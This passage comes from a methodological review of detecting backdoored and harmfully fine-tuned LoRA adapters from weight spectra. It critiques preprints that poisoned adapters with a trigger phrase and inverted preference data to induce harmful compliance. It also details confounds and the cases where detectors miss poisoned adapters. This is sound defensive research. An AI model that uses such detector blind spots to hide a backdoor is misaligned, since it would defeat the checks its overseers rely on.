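|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8, 2 | 2.0, 2.1 | +0.1 | 2.60, 2.50 | −0.10 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6, 4 | 3.0, 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.40, 2.31 | −0.09 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4, 6 | 4.5, 4.6 | +0.1 | 2.20, 2.12 | −0.08 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2, 8 | 6.5, 6.4 | −0.1 | 2.00, 1.93 | −0.07 |
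| Whole collection, pooled | 20, 20 | 3.25, 4.75 | +1.50 | 2.40, 2.12 | −0.28 |
| Average of matched differences | | | +0.025 | | −0.085 |

In the pooled collection, the poisoned adapters have norms 46 per cent larger than the benign ones. Matching the training settings reduces the difference to less than 1 per cent, and its sign varies. Nearly all of the original difference came from differences in learning rate.

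The difference in stable rank also shrinks, to less than a third of its pooled size, but it is negative at every learning rate. If variation between seeds can't explain this difference, the poisoned data changed the shape of the spectrum. The effect weakens slightly as the learning rate rises, which is an interaction between the data and the learning rate.

Even so, no single threshold on stable rank reliably separates poisoned adapters from benign ones. A benign adapter trained at the highest learning rate has a stable rank of 2.00, lower than a typical poisoned adapter at any of the other three rates. Any threshold classifies at most five of the eight averages correctly. A separate threshold for each learning rate might work if a defender knew the rate, but the configuration file published with an adapter normally lists only the rank and α, not the learning rate or the number of steps.

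### How often would chance give the same result?

With few adapters, strong-looking results can occur by chance. Even if the behaviour has no effect, three poisoned and three benign adapters separate perfectly in either direction 1 time in 10. If the direction is stated beforehand, the chance is 1 in 20, because only one of the 6!/(3!3!) = 20 equally likely arrangements of the labels fits. With three pairs, all three differences have the stated sign by chance 1 time in 8.

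| Adapters in each group | Perfect separation, stated direction | Perfect separation, either direction | Every pair has the stated sign | Every pair has the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 252 | 1 in 126 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 16 |
| 6 | 1 in 924 | 1 in 462 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 32 |

The columns for signs apply to pairs that share a seed, but the columns for separation don't, because they assume that the adapters are independent. The probabilities for signs are higher because every pair can differ in the same direction even when the two groups overlap, which makes that result easier to obtain.

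Three pairs are thus too few to establish a difference at a single configuration. A researcher who wants to establish one at the central configuration should train more pairs there, perhaps eight, since the probability that all eight would show the stated sign by chance is 1 in 256. Three pairs can be enough at the other configurations because agreement across configurations adds evidence.

A permutation test uses the sizes of the differences as well as their signs. The researcher randomly swaps the labels "poisoned" and "benign" within each pair, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. If few of the relabelled averages are as extreme as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains that the shuffling must be consistent with the null hypothesis, so the swaps must stay within pairs. If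 the behaviour has no effect, the two adapters in a pair are interchangeable, but adapters trained at different learning rates are not.

With few pairs, the researcher can try every relabelling, which *How do my distributions differ?* recommends where possible. The 13-configuration design has 39 pairs and about 550 billion relabellings, so the researcher has to use a random sample of them. If b of w sampled relabellings give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* justifies this formula. For example, 37 such results in 9,999 relabellings give a p-value of 0.0038. The added 1 counts the real labelling, so the p-value cannot be zero.

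*When Certificates Fail* (2026), a study of models that decode brain signals, uses this kind of paired test, with one-sided p-values based on the expected sign. It treats the results of one experiment run with several seeds as descriptive evidence rather than conventional significance tests. It is sensible to treat three pairs at one configuration the same way.

A small average p-value doesn't establish that the sign is consistent, so the decision rule needs a second part. Requiring the same sign at every configuration is too strict. Suppose the behaviour's true effect is the same everywhere and as large as the standard deviation of the differences between pairs, and that the noise is normally distributed. The average of three pairs at one configuration then has the correct sign 96 per cent of the time, but the averages at all 13 configurations have the correct sign only 58 per cent of the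 time. For all 48 configurations in the full grid, the
 figure is 13 per cent.

A better rule would require at least 11 of the 13 averages to have the predicted sign. Under the same assumptions, a real effect passes about 98 per cent of the time, and the chance of passing with no effect is 92/8,192, or 1.1 per cent. The researcher can then train more pairs at any configuration with the opposite sign to see whether the exception is real.

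Testing many statistics raises the risk of a false finding. With three adapters in each group and 20 independent statistics, the chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly in the predicted direction is 64 per cent. If either direction counts, it is 88 per cent. Spectral statistics are correlated, so the real risk is lower but can still be large. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about the internal geometry of biological models. About 40 looked positive at first, roughly 27 passed the main control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest one.

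Naming one primary statistic avoids most of this problem. For the others, the researcher can put every statistic on a common scale, calculate all of them for each relabelling, and keep only the most extreme value. The researcher then compares each observed difference with these extreme values, which show how large a difference chance can produce across the whole set.

Checkpoints of one run don't count as separate adapters in any of these calculations. Twenty checkpoints from the same run share the same initial A and most of their training history, so if the first has an unusually high stable rank, the rest probably do too. Separate runs of different lengths have a similar problem if they share a seed, as Paul's DPO adapters do, since they all used seed 42.

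### Comparing the effect with seeds and settings

A difference can be statistically clear and still be small compared with ordinary variation. For a given statistic, the difference within pair s at configuration c is

D(c, s) = β + δ(c) + ε(c, s)

where β is the behaviour's average effect, δ(c) is how far the effect at this configuration departs from the average, and ε(c, s) is the noise from the seed. The δ terms are the interactions between behaviour and settings.

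Suppose β is −0.085, the paired differences within a configuration have a standard deviation of 0.06, and the 13 configuration averages, each over three pairs, have a standard deviation of 0.04. Seed noise alone would give these averages a standard deviation of 0.06/√3, or about 0.035. Subtracting the variances leaves 0.0016 − 0.0012 = 0.0004, so the δ terms have a standard deviation of about 0.02. This is about a quarter of the size of the average effect, so a true change of sign at one of these configurations would be surprising.

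A study should also compare the effect with two kinds of variation among benign adapters. The spread between seeds at one configuration determines how easily a matched experiment can detect the behaviour, while the spread between configurations determines whether a defender who doesn't know the settings could use the statistic. In the worked example, the benign averages have a standard deviation of 0.26 across learning rates, which is three times the effect of the poisoned data.

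The spread between seeds can be large. In Lelle's adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model, poisoning shifted the main norm statistic by 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ on average, while adapters with the same number of poisoned examples but different seeds differed by up to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. Adapters with the same seed differed by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, regardless of how many poisoned examples each had. Pairing adapters by seed would therefore remove much of the noise, but perhaps not enough to detect such a small shift with three pairs.

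If the statistic has variance σ² in each group and correlation ρ between the two adapters in a pair, the difference within a pair has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.9, one pair with a shared seed estimates the difference between groups as precisely as ten pairs of unrelated adapters. When ρ is near zero, pairing adds almost no precision.

### Testing a classifier on unseen settings

Many researchers combine several statistics in a classifier instead of testing one at a time. If they split the adapters into training and test sets at random, both sets will contain adapters from the same configurations. The test then shows whether the classifier works for new seeds, but not whether it works for new settings.

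The researcher should instead hold out a whole configuration, train the classifier on the other 12, and repeat this until each configuration has been the test set once. Any rescaling of the statistics must be fitted on the training configurations only. A harder test holds out every configuration that shares one setting, such as rank 32, so the classifier has to work beyond the range it was trained on.

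With three adapters in each group, the AUC for one held-out configuration rests on only nine comparisons, so without ties it moves in steps of 1/9 (1.00, 0.89, 0.78 and so on). The average over all 13 configurations is more informative. Accuracy at a fixed threshold should accompany it, because the AUC measures only whether the classifier ranks the adapters correctly.

Accuracy and AUC can disagree. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a classifier that reads adapter weights directly. Its developers tested it on adapter ranks and types of backdoor attack that it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on one kind of attack detected a related kind with 95 per cent accuracy, but transfer between other attacks was mostly poor, with accuracy as low as 50 per cent. The AUC suggested that the scores still contained some useful information, so at least part of the failure came from the threshold.

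As another check, the researcher can train a baseline classifier on only the settings, such as rank, scaling factor, learning rate, number of steps and dataset size. In a fully crossed sweep, both adapters in each pair have the same settings and get the same score, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 if the researcher holds out whole pairs. A higher AUC means the settings are imbalanced between the two groups, perhaps because someone excluded failed runs from only one of them.

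The baseline is even more useful for adapters collected from elsewhere. Suppose 80 per cent of benign adapters were trained with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and the rest with 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the proportions were reversed for poisoned adapters. A classifier given only the learning rate would reach an AUC of 0.80. A spectral classifier with the same AUC might have detected only the difference in learning rate.

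This worry is realistic because simple weight statistics can predict a lot about how a network was trained. Eilertsen and colleagues summarised each layer with measures such as the mean, variance and percentiles of its weights. A linear classifier using these summaries identified the dataset, optimizer and activation function almost as well as a deep network that took all the weights as input. The deep network predicted all six properties they tested fairly well except batch size. Dataset size should be included in the baseline because of Salama and colleagues' results on image generators.

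Researchers can also test the classifier by shuffling labels. *When Certificates Fail* shuffles the training labels after splitting the data but leaves the test labels unchanged. For a sweep of adapters, this would mean shuffling labels within the training pairs, retraining the classifier and testing it on the held-out pairs with their correct labels. Over many shuffles, the average AUC should be close to 0.5. If it isn't, information about the test set has probably leaked into training.

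### Placebo comparisons

Even a clear difference between poisoned and benign adapters might have little to do with the backdoor, since any change in training data could alter the spectrum. A placebo comparison tests this by running the same analysis on adapters trained on two benign tasks, with one task labelled as the "behaviour".

The idea resembles a well-known neuroscience test from 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported brain activity related to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the test with a language model whose weights are random. Without a correction for multiple tests, some of the model's internal activity appeared to be related to whether film reviews were positive or negative. The paper notes that the correction removes this easy case. In harder cases,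 an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

The permutation test may give a tiny p-value for the effect of poisoned data on the stable rank even if switching from a mathematics task to a coding task has a larger effect.

The placebo has to go through every step of the analysis, including any selection of statistics, layers or thresholds. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, warns that a control without the selection steps underestimates how often a method finds something that isn't there. The paper measures the strength of a finding by how much more often the result appears when the claim is true than when it is false.

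Suppose a decision rule detects 90 per cent of real backdoors and is meant to give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. A positive result should then be 18 times as likely with a backdoor as without one. But if four out of ten placebo comparisons between benign tasks also pass the rule, a positive result is only 2.25 times as likely (0.9/0.4). Five benign tasks give ten such comparisons, which require 15 adapters with three seeds per task at the central configuration. Because the comparisons share adapters, they give only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate.

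Comparing adapters trained on two random samples from the same benign dataset is also a useful check. The samples do not differ in behaviour or task, so the decision rule should pass only about as often as its stated error rate. If it passes much more often, the analysis contains a mistake.

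## What did comparisons that matched their settings find?

Two single-author preprints from 2026 come closest to a matched comparison. In May, Lelle compared adapters with and without a backdoor at identical settings. In March, Paul compared adapters trained towards two kinds of bad behaviour at identical settings, though the benign adapters in that study came from a different training method. Any uncited arithmetic below is this reference's own.

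### Clean and backdoored adapters on a small model

Lelle's main base model is Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The clean and poisoned adapters share the settings listed earlier, including rank 16 and an α of 16. There are 4 clean adapters, each trained with a different seed, and 30 poisoned ones, with three seeds for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24.

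Every layer has four attention modules, which move information between tokens, and three MLP modules (gate, up and down), which process each token separately. For each adapter, Lelle reduced the spectra of all 196 modules to 19 candidate statistics. The table gives the AUC for the main statistics, along with results for two other base models discussed below. "Norm" means the Frobenius norm adjusted for matrix size.

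| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of norms across modules | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Mean norm, MLP modules | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Mean norm, all modules | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Mean norm, attention modules | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Mean log ratio of B's norm to A's | 0.867 | 0.658 | 1.000 |
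| Mean entropy, MLP modules | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Mean entropy, all modules | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Mean participation ratio, all modules | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.778 |
| Concentration in the largest singular values | 0.52–0.64 | | |

On the 1.5B model, the poisoned adapters had slightly larger updates, with norms 1.9 to 2.9 per cent higher in the MLP modules and 0.4 to 1.4 per cent higher in the attention modules. The modules with the largest norms also had the largest increases, so the norms were more spread out, and their standard deviation separated the two groups perfectly.

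The concentration statistics stayed near chance, and Lelle concludes that the backdoor doesn't appear as a dominant singular direction. (*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), by contrast, reports high concentration and low entropy in backdoored adapters.) But the shape of the spectrum did change somewhat, with lower MLP entropy in the poisoned adapter in 110 of the 120 possible pairs. Entropy can fall without the largest singular value gaining much if several leading directions grow together relative to the tail. It's also possible that larger updates have lower entropy at these settings, whatever the training data. Benign adapters trained for slightly longer would test that.

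### How wide is the gap?

The standard deviation of norms separated the clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, but by a narrow margin. It ran from 1.024 to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ in the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ in the poisoned ones. The gap between the groups is 0.010 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of the 0.028 × 10⁻⁴ spread within the clean group. Lelle describes the margin as about an order of magnitude relative to that spread, which the published ranges don't support.

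Another figure for the margin looks wrong. Lelle reports that, among the poisoned adapters the behavioural tests missed, the largest distance above the clean maximum is 3.81 × 10⁻⁵. But the highest of all 30 poisoned adapters is only 0.67 × 10⁻⁵ above that maximum, so the reported figure should probably be 3.81 × 10⁻⁶.

Four clean adapters are also too few to set a reliable threshold. Lelle sets it at the highest clean value, so a fifth clean adapter trained with the same recipe and a new seed would have a one in five chance of exceeding it and raising a false alarm. Lelle acknowledges that the clean group is small and that the threshold describes these four adapters, not clean adapters in general.

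The 30 poisoned adapters provide less evidence than 30 independent adapters would, because they share three seeds. If all 34 adapters were independent, a single statistic named beforehand would separate the groups perfectly by chance 1 time in 46,376. If adapters that share a seed counted as one observation, the comparison would be 4 against 3 and the chance would be 1 in 35. The real figure is somewhere between these two, but the statistic was also the best of 19, which makes a chance separation more likely.

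Still, the average shift of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ is large compared with the seed noise at this scale, about 4.2 times the standard deviation among the clean adapters. Several related norm statistics moved in the same direction. The poisoned data very probably enlarged the updates on this model, though the AUC may not stay perfect with more clean adapters.

### Did the statistic respond to the backdoor?

Adapters that were trained on poisoned data but learned no working backdoor are a useful check. Lelle trained three of these, separate from the group of 30, with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples respectively. Their attack success rates were 0, 0 and 1.7 per cent, and a clean adapter's rate was also 1.7 per cent.

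| Poisoned examples | Attack success | Standard deviation of norms (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four adapters) | about 2% | 1.024–1.052 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.113 |
| 20 (mean of four adapters) | about 70% | 1.085 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.111 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.133 |

All three exceeded the clean maximum, and the adapter with 10 poisoned examples had a higher value than the average for adapters with 20. A working backdoor can't explain this, so something else about the poisoned data must have enlarged the updates, unless the seed did.

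One possible explanation is that the contradictory labels force the adapter to learn an exception. Another is the slightly lower exposure to clean examples. The control described earlier, with the trigger present and the label unchanged, would help distinguish between them. The evidence is weak because the three adapters share one seed.

A separate experiment shows that the modules whose norms grow most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for the backdoor. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on 30 prompts containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of one kind of module, in four consecutive layers at a time, with a clean adapter's outputs on the same prompts. If the attack then fails, the replaced modules contributed to it. Without replacement, the attack worked 73 per cent of the time.

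| Module replaced | Norm growth from poisoning | Lowest attack success after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gate (MLP) | 2.91% | 10% |
| Down (MLP) | 1.87% | 3% |
| Value (attention) | 0.40% | 47% |

The gate modules had grown more, but replacing the down modules disrupted the attack more thoroughly. In an earlier version of the preprint, Lelle had inferred from the norms that the backdoor ran through the gate modules, but he withdrew that claim after this test. The test used one clean and one poisoned adapter, so the ranking could differ with other seeds.

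### Seed noise on the 7B model

Lelle repeated the comparison on Qwen 2.5 7B with the same data, trigger and settings, and the separation disappeared. The best of the 19 statistics had an AUC of 0.697. At a threshold with no false positives, it detected 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters.

The larger model learned the backdoor more easily, so a weaker backdoor can't explain this. With 15 poisoned examples, attack success averaged 96 per cent on the 7B model and 31 per cent on the 1.5B model. From the 1.5B model to the 7B model, the average shift from poisoning fell from 4.6 to 0.53 × 10⁻⁶, while the standard deviation among clean adapters rose from 1.1 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. Lelle calculates that the ratio of signal to noise therefore fell from 4.2 to 0.26. As described earlier, the seed influenced the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did.

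Even the shift of 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ may mostly reflect an imbalance in the seeds. Seed 42 tended to give the highest values, between 6.23 and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵, while seed 1 gave values between 5.73 and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵. Nine of the 19 poisoned adapters used seed 42, including all four with 20 or more poisoned examples, compared with one of the four clean adapters.

For the adapters with 3 to 15 poisoned examples, Lelle used seeds 1, 2 and 42 equally often. Their average is 6.14 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as the clean average of 6.13 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves a shift of only about 0.1 × 10⁻⁶. (The clean average also includes seed 99, so even this comparison isn't fully balanced.)

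Comparing adapters within a seed suggests that poisoning may still enlarge the updates at 7B when there is enough of it, but the evidence comes from a single seed. The published ranges imply that the clean adapter with seed 42 has a value between 6.23 and 6.32 × 10⁻⁵. The four adapters with 20 to 50 poisoned examples average 6.36 × 10⁻⁵, which is 0.4 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ higher than the clean adapter.

Lelle suggests subtracting a clean baseline built from several seeds, which might recover the signal. A researcher could go further and subtract the clean adapter trained with the same seed, but a defender normally can't do that for a stranger's adapter because the seed is unlikely to be published.

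The seed imbalance also affects Lelle's claim about where the backdoor shows up, which is that the up modules grew most at 7B and the gate modules grew most at 1.5B. At 7B, with 25 or more poisoned examples, the up modules grew by 3.63 per cent and the gate modules by 1.68 per cent. But these figures come from comparing three adapters that all used seed 42 with a clean average over four seeds, so some of the apparent growth could come from the seed.

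In a later comment on the preprint's Hugging Face page, Lelle reports that the standard deviation of norms again separated the groups perfectly on Qwen 14B. Lelle takes this as a sign that the failure is specific to the 7B model rather than a trend with scale. That may be right, but the comment doesn't give the number of adapters or seeds, and a perfect AUC would mean little with only three in each group.

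### A different winning statistic on Llama

Lelle trained three clean and three poisoned adapters on Llama 3.2 1B, which comes from another model family, using the same three seeds in both groups. The statistic that had worked best on Qwen 1.5B was barely better than chance here, with an AUC of 0.556. Four other statistics separated the groups perfectly.

If the 19 candidate statistics were independent, the earlier calculation for three adapters in each group implies a 62 per cent probability that at least one would separate the groups perfectly in a stated direction by chance. The probability rises to 86 per cent if either direction counts. Finding a statistic that perfectly separates groups this small is therefore weak evidence.

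The four statistics that perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters are not four independent confirmations, because they all measure the size of the update. The mean norm over all modules is a weighted average of the attention and MLP means, and the ratio of B's norm to A's mostly tracks how far B has grown from zero. The margin was narrow again, with the lowest poisoned mean norm only 1.1 per cent above the highest clean one.

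The mean norm was higher in the poisoned adapters on all three base models, so someone planning a new study could reasonably choose it as the primary statistic and predict the same direction. The result on Llama would then have a 1 in 20 probability of occurring by chance, which is only suggestive for a first replication.

The two base models also learned different backdoors from the same poisoned data, in which the trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Qwen 1.5B learned to respond to "RFC", so other RFC citations also set off the backdoor. Llama learned to respond to the opening "per". In its two strongest backdoors, prefixes beginning with those letters worked 84 to 90 per cent of the time, even when the rest of the prefix was nonsense.

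Lelle suggests that a narrow trigger might enlarge a few modules and so increase the spread of norms, while a broad trigger might enlarge all of them evenly. The idea fits the two models, but Lelle proposed it after seeing the results, and the Llama group is too small to test it. Lelle also trained Qwen adapters on a quite different trigger phrase, which could have tested the idea, but reports only behavioural results for them. The weight findings therefore all come from one trigger and one classification task.

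### Why the threshold failed across ranks

For the rank ablation, Lelle trained 12 more adapters on Qwen 1.5B. Ranks 8 and 32 each had three clean adapters and three whose training data included 25 poisoned examples. The standard deviation of norms and two mean norms each had an AUC of 1.00 at both ranks. By the same calculation as for Llama, the result at either rank alone is weak evidence. But the rank 16 results had already identified the best statistic and the direction of its difference, and that statistic separated the adapters in the same direction at both new ranks. If the results at the two ranks were independent, this would happen by chance 1 time in 400, but they weren't, because both ranks used the same three seeds.

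The numerical threshold didn't carry over. The first rows of the table give the published ranges of the standard deviation of norms, and the last two give those ranges multiplied by γ.

| All values × 10⁻⁴ except γ | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, as published | 0.775–0.813 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.255–1.281 |
| Poisoned, as published | 0.829–0.855 | 1.062–1.119 | 1.304–1.343 |
| γ, if α stayed at 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
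| Clean, multiplied by γ | 1.550–1.626 | 1.024–1.052 | 0.628–0.641 |
| Poisoned, multiplied by γ | 1.658–1.710 | 1.062–1.119 | 0.652–0.672 |

The rank-16 threshold of 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ is above every published value at rank 8 and below every published value at rank 32, so it missed all the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones at rank 32. Poisoning raised the statistic by roughly 4 to 6 per cent within each rank, while moving from rank 8 to rank 32 raised it by about 60 per cent.

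The direction of that rank effect may be an artefact of leaving out the scaling factor γ. Lelle writes the update as ΔW = BA and says that the ablation changed only the rank. If α therefore stayed at 16 and the analysis left out γ, the true updates were twice as large as published at rank 8 and half as large at rank 32. The order of the ranks would then reverse, because the stored product BA grows by only 20 to 30 per cent each time the rank doubles, which is too little to offset the halving of γ.

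With γ included, the same threshold would fail in the opposite way, flagging every clean adapter at rank 8 and missing every poisoned one at rank 32. The paper implies both conditions but states neither, so anyone reusing these numbers should first check the code that Lelle lists with the preprint. At rank 16, γ is 1, so the main results are the same either way. The AUCs at ranks 8 and 32 are also unaffected, because every adapter of a given rank has the same γ.

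But the omission would matter for one of Lelle's explanations. Poisoning enlarged the gate modules by 4.55 per cent at rank 8 and by 2.59 per cent at rank 32. Lelle attributes the smaller percentage to the larger starting norms at high rank, an explanation that fails if the true norms are smaller at high rank.

Lelle recommends reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrating a threshold for each rank. Lelle also expects that a rank-normalised statistic would take little engineering work, but it may be harder than that. If we assume that the clean values follow a power of the rank, and fit that power to the values at ranks 8 and 32, the fit predicts about 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 16. The measured clean average is 1.043 × 10⁻⁴, and this 4 per cent error is about as large as the effect of the poisoned data.

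Rank is the only LoRA setting that Lelle varied. Weight decay probably matters little in runs this short, as calculated earlier, but the learning rate can have a large effect. In Xie and Alanwar's Mistral runs, halving it cut the largest singular value by slightly more than half. If norms respond in similar proportion here, a learning rate 4 or 5 per cent higher would change a clean adapter's norm as much as the poisoned data does. Lelle says that optimiser settings, training duration and the choice of target modules are untested, and that the most important next step is to find out whether the separation survives when they vary.

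### Two objectives trained with the same settings

Paul studied harmful compliance and a loss of helpfulness, using adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the better of two answers, with separate sets for harmlessness and helpfulness. Paul swapped the labels and used DPO to train eight adapters on the harmlessness set and six on the helpfulness set, so that the model learned to prefer the answers people had rejected.

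In the matched part of the study, all 14 adapters have rank 8, α of 16, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a β of 0.1, 200 training examples and seed 42. Within each group, training lasted between 50 and 2,000 steps. The comparison is between two harmful objectives, so it can show whether spectra depend on what the adapter learned, but not whether harmful adapters differ from benign ones.

Before the main experiment, Paul ran a pilot with six adapters, four trained for harmlessness and two for helpfulness. Paul trained a classifier on five adapters and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each adapter. The AUC was 1.00 with shape statistics and 0.275 with magnitude statistics. Adapters trained for the same number of steps had matching magnitudes under both objectives. Paul concluded that magnitude can't identify the objective and added direction statistics to the plan.

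The pilot is too small to support much. By chance, a single statistic would completely separate the four adapters from the other two in a stated direction 1 time in 15. The AUC of 0.275 is also odd, because an AUC over eight pairs must be a multiple of 1/8, or of 1/16 if there are ties. It may be an average of several AUCs.

Leaving out one adapter at a time can produce an AUC far below 0.5 even when there is no signal, so such results don't need a geometric explanation either. Using only the query matrices, the pilot got an AUC of 0.00, which Paul reads as an inverted signal. The pilot had two helpfulness adapters and four harmlessness adapters. Holding out a helpfulness adapter leaves helpfulness as one in five of the training adapters, compared with two in five when a harmlessness adapter is held out. A classifier that learns only this share gives every helpfulness adapter a lower helpfulness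 score than every harmlessness adapter, which makes the AUC exactly 0.00.

In the main experiment, a classifier using all the statistics separated the two objectives with an AUC of 1.00. The test set had only five adapters, presumably three trained on one objective and two on the other, so the AUC would be based on six pairs.

| Matrices used | AUC for harmlessness against helpfulness | 95% confidence interval | Pairs ranked correctly, if the test set had six |
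|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.50 | 0.00–1.00 | 3 |
| Value only | 0.83 | 0.25–1.00 | 5 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00–1.00 | 6 |

Paul infers that query matrices can be used to detect that an adapter has drifted, and value matrices to identify how. This inference rests on a difference of two or three pairs, and the confidence intervals for the single matrices cover most of the possible range. Paul recognises that the interval for the two matrices used together has no width because resampling perfectly separated adapters always gives perfect separation. Randomly ordering a group of three adapters and a group of two would separate them perfectly in a stated direction 1 time in 10.

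### One trajectory for each objective?

The shared seed is a more basic problem than the small test set. If two runs use the same seed, the same 200 examples and the same learning rate schedule, a 150-step run repeats the 50-step run and then continues, so adapters with different step counts may be close to snapshots of a single run. Even if the schedule is scaled to each run's length, the runs start from the same A matrix and train on the same data. The 14 adapters could therefore amount to little more than one harmlessness run and one helpfulness run.

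A random split then puts neighbouring points from the same path into both the training and test sets. A classifier can succeed by recognising which path an adapter belongs to, without learning anything that would apply to a new seed or a different set of 200 examples.

Paul's most striking result has the same weakness. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Paul applied it to the full weight updates, about 352 million numbers per adapter. The first component perfectly separated the two objectives and had almost no correlation with the number of steps (−0.06). The second component had a correlation of 0.59 with the number of steps. Paul had expected the first component to reflect training length.

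Two separate training paths would produce much the same picture whatever distinguished them. The first component would point from one path to the other, and a later one would run along them. Two runs on different samples of the same harmlessness data might separate just as well. A placebo comparison of that kind, with new seeds, would show whether the first component reflects the objective or merely the run. (The method section announces this analysis for 14 adapters and the results give 18, which is the number if Paul included four older DPO adapters from a proof of concept.)

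The classifier gave direction statistics ten times the average weight of shape statistics and 30 times that of magnitude statistics. These ratios are hard to interpret because each weight depends on the units of its statistic, and Paul doesn't say whether the statistics were first put on a common scale. Paul also doesn't give a separate AUC for shape statistics in the main experiment, so the claim that shape alone identifies the objective still depends on the six pilot adapters.

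Paul found that training on inverted harmlessness and on inverted helpfulness, with equal settings and the same seed, gave updates of similar size but with different singular vectors. This doesn't contradict Lelle's result that poisoning changed the size, because Lelle compared a task with the same task plus an exception, while Paul compared two objectives that may be about equally hard to learn. Lelle didn't compute direction statistics.

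### The benign group

Paul's ten benign adapters share the base model, and apparently the rank and target modules, with the DPO adapters. They differ in training method, and each has its own seed. Paul doesn't report their learning rate, step count, batch size or number of examples. Every comparison between benign and harmful adapters had an AUC of 1.00, but any of these differences could have produced that result. Paul doesn't list this problem among the paper's seven limitations.

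In the proof of concept, the gap between the harmful and benign adapters depended on how long Paul trained the harmful ones relative to the benign ones, so the unreported step count could change the result. Update norms rose with the number of DPO steps, and by 600 steps the Frobenius norm, effective rank and stable rank had all come within 4 per cent of the benign average. A comparison of averages would have shown a clear difference at 50 steps and almost none at 600.

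The classifier still succeeded at 600 steps, which Paul attributes to patterns across layers that don't show up in the averages. These patterns could come from the harmful objective or equally from DPO, in which case an adapter trained on the original preferences would have similar ones.

Results for individual matrices also changed between stages of the study. The value matrices distinguished benign from DPO adapters no better than chance in the early data, but perfectly in the main experiment.

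### Update size and harmful compliance

Paul also tested the adapters' behaviour on the benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. The inverted-harmlessness adapters complied with an average of 26.6 per cent of the instructions (about 88), and the benign adapters with 11.2 per cent (about 37). The difference of 15.4 percentage points exceeded the ten-point threshold Paul had set in advance. With GPT-4o as a second automated judge, the gap was 11.3 points.

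Compliance increased with training length, with a rank correlation of 0.986 across the six step counts, and levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Among the same adapters, the Frobenius norm had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. Paul suggests that the norm could be used to estimate the severity of drift once its type is known. But norm and compliance both rise with the number of steps, so they would be correlated even if the size of the update had no direct connection with harm. Varying the norm at a fixed step count, for example by changing the learning rate, would be a better test.

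The helpfulness adapters, which were trained with the same settings, provide a partial check. Their norms also grew with training, but their compliance averaged only 15.3 per cent and had no clear relation to step count (rank correlation 0.37). A large norm therefore doesn't indicate harmful compliance unless the objective is already known.

On the general link between geometry and behaviour, Paul reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between the classifier's drift score and compliance across 24 benign and DPO adapters. Drift scores were near 0.001 for every benign adapter and near 0.999 for every DPO adapter, so, as Paul notes, the correlation mainly reflects which group an adapter came from. A label recording only the training method could reach a correlation of 0.85 if every DPO adapter were more compliant than every benign one. The 0.72 correlation is therefore not evidence that the spectrum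 predicts harm better than the training method alone would.

### Adapters made without training

Paul made ten more adapters by activation steering, without gradient descent. This method takes the difference between a model's internal activations on contrasting prompts and treats it as a direction for a trait. Paul converted these directions into LoRA matrices and scaled them to various strengths. Six adapters were meant to weaken refusals and four to make the model sycophantic.

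A classifier trained to distinguish DPO adapters from benign ones had the AUC of 0.00 mentioned at the start when tested on these adapters. Paul concludes that the two training methods move the weights in opposite directions relative to the benign average, and that a monitor needs calibrating for each method.

The practical advice is sound, but the result doesn't fully support the explanation. An AUC that ranks steering adapters against DPO adapters doesn't show how either scores relative to benign ones. If steering adapters had drift scores of 0.90 and DPO adapters had scores of 0.99, the AUC would also be 0.00, yet a detector could still flag both. Steering updates also have essentially one singular direction instead of the several found in trained updates, so their shape statistics fall outside the range of the classifier's training data.

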